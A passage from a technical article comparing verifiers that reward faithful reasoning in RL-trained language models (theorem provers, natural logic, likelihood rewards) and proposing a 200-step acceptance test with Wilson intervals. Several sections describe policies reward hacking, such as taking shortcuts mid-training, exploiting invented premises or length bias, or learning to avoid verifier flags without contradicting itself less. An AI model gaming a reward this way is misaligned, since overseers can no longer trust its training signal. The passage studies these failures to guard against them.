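The team used the prover to score eight answers to each of about 6,000 questions, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the best answers and on pairs of good and bad ones. They repeated this with three other scoring methods. The paper gives average accuracies of 71.4% for the prover, 66.0% for a general process reward model, 64.3% for confidence and 60.2% for GPT-4o as judge. But the prover's eight published test scores average 68.9% and the process reward model's average 67.3%, which reduces the prover's lead from 5.4 points to about 1.5.

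The prover makes checking slow. Jundong Xu and colleagues scored all their answers before training and warn that scoring new answers during reinforcement learning would take longer.

The added assumptions also create a new way to fail. In the museum example, a policy infers from the existence of a café that the museum opens at nine. If the language model adds the assumption that museums with cafés open at nine, the prover will correctly confirm a worthless step. A separate score is supposed to check that the premises come from the source text, but it measures only how similar the sentences are, so "100 mg" and "100 mcg" would probably score as almost identical.

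Natural logic avoids the translation by working with the words themselves. In *Natural Logic at the Core*, Shi, Ding and colleagues (2025) used it to reward a model that builds proofs from science facts. Their program pairs phrases from two sentences and assigns each pair one of seven relations. For example, "sunflower" is narrower than "flower", so "She picked a sunflower" entails "She picked a flower". Negation reverses the direction, so "She picked no flower" entails "She picked no sunflower". The program combines the relations step by step into a verdict on the whole sentence.

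The paper reports better proofs on EntailmentBank, a collection of science explanations. The method gives a reason for each verdict, which would be useful in law or medicine. But a wrong match between phrases can produce a wrong verdict, and long clauses with distant exceptions are hard to match.

*LCR-RAG* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies logic checks to retrieval. Its reward penalizes contradictions and incomplete chains of inference, and the policy learns to rewrite its search queries and correct its reasoning. The system outperformed other retrieval systems on three general question-answering datasets, including when the retrieved sources conflicted.

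### Rewards from the policy's own probabilities

Likelihood-based rewards need no separate verifier. They measure how much more probable an answer becomes when the policy has the right document. In Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, the contribution of the evidence to an answer $y$ is

$$E(y)=\log P(y\mid q,D)-\min_{d\in D^+}\log P(y\mid q,D\setminus\{d\}),$$

where $q$ is the question, $D$ is the set of retrieved documents and $D^+$ contains the documents that annotators marked as relevant. The program removes each relevant document in turn and keeps the largest drop in log-probability. The reward is $E(y)/\sqrt T$ for an answer of $T$ tokens, or zero if $E(y)$ is below a threshold.

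Suppose a 16-token answer has a log-probability of −8 with the old museum guide and −20 without it. Then $E(y)=12$ and the reward is $12/4=3$. The policy computes these values, so the main extra computation is processing each answer once more for every relevant document.

Models trained with this reward scored over three points higher than comparable models on PRGB, a test of whether answers follow the documents instead of the model's memory. But the reward measures how much an answer depends on a document, not whether it agrees with the document. For example, if a guide says only that a museum opens at nine on weekdays, the answer "The museum opens at nine on weekends" could still score highly, because the guide makes the words "opens at nine" more likely.

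The reward also still favours longer answers. If every token gains the same amount $\varepsilon$ from the document, then $E(y)=\varepsilon T$ and the reward is $\varepsilon\sqrt T$, so doubling an answer's length raises its reward by 41%.

An answer can faithfully repeat a document's error, so Tan and colleagues also multiply the reward by 1 if the answer is correct and by 0 if it is wrong. Before multiplying, they rescale the rewards in each group to run from 0 to 1, so the answer with the lowest contribution gets zero, like a wrong answer, even if it is correct.

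The table compares the alternatives with a fine-tuned entailment model.

| Alternative | Evidence on accuracy | Cost | New way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | About ten points better than small fine-tuned models on GRACE | Higher for every check, but little labeling | Gives nearly every step the same verdict |
| Theorem prover | Slightly better than a process reward model on logic questions | Translation and proof for every step | Proves a bad step from an invented assumption |
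| Natural logic | Better proofs from science facts | Needs phrase matching for every step | Matches the wrong phrases |
| Policy's own probabilities | Over three points better on PRGB | Extra passes through the policy, and labeled documents | Rewards a misreading that depends on the document |

These results come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. A prover is most useful alongside an entailment model, as is the calculator suggested earlier for numbers and dates.

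### An acceptance test with 200 labeled steps

Before training a policy, a developer can test any of these verifiers on 200 steps from documents not used to build it. If 3% of steps are contradictions, a random sample would contain only about six, which is too few to measure recall precisely. A verifier that catches five of them could have a true recall anywhere from 44% to 97%.

A better test set has 60 contradictions, 60 neutral steps and 80 entailed steps. As many of the contradictions as possible should come from the policy's own output. Experts should find some of these by reading steps that no verifier has flagged, because a set built only from flagged steps would overstate recall. Edited pairs can supply the remaining contradictions, including 20 of a kind absent from the training data.

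For a rate $\hat p$ measured on $n$ steps, Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval with $z=1.96$:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

These made-up results show how much 200 steps can establish:

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions caught | 51 of 60 (85%) | 74% to 92% |
| Contradictions of the unseen kind caught | 14 of 20 (70%) | 48% to 85% |
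| False alarms on other steps | 7 of 140 (5%) | 2.4% to 10% |

The uncertainty about the false-alarm rate matters most. If 3% of real steps are contradictions and the verifier catches 85% of them, the share of penalties that are deserved could be anywhere from 21% to 52%. If neutral steps cause more false alarms than entailed ones, the developer should also reweight the false-alarm rate to match the mix of neutral and entailed steps that the policy writes.

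The intervals assume independent steps, so no document should supply more than a few. The developer should set the pass marks before looking at the results. A reasonable rule might require a lower limit above 70% for recall and an upper limit of at most 10% for false alarms. This verifier would barely pass, and its result on the unseen kind would justify collecting more examples.

The same 60 contradictions can show that fine-tuning helped only if it helped a lot. Suppose the new verifier catches ten that the old one missed and misses three that the old one caught. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 9% of the time.

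The developer next tests how much the verifier's scores vary. The policy writes eight answers to each of 50 questions, and the developer calculates the standard deviation of the verifier's part of the reward across the eight answers to each question. If it is close to zero for most questions, the verifier fails the test, however accurate it is.

The spread of scores within a group can also come from noise, especially when the judge is a language model. Scoring the same answers several times shows how much of it does. If repeated scores for one answer have a standard deviation of 0.10 and scores within a group have one of 0.12, noise accounts for $0.10^2/0.12^2$, or about 69%, of the variance. Experts should also compare the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in some groups to check that the higher-scoring ones have fewer contradictions.

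Finally, the developer does a short training run on each of two copies of the policy, one with the answer reward alone and the other with the verifier added, using the same questions and number of steps. In the medical search agent described earlier, shortcuts appeared between steps 60 and 140, so 200 steps is a sensible minimum. A longer run would still need monitoring, since one mathematics verifier failed only after about 450 steps.

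A verifier from a different model family, trained on different data, then judges steps from both copies. Experts check a sample of its verdicts without knowing which copy wrote the steps. Suppose it flags 6% of the steps from the answer-only copy and 4% from the other. If experts confirm 60% of the flags in both cases, the rate of confirmed contradictions falls from 3.6% to 2.4%. But if they confirm 45% of the first copy's flags and 75% of the second's, the rates are 2.7% and 3.0%. The policy would then have learned to trigger fewer false alarms without contradicting itself any less, and the fine-tuned verifier should get more training data.
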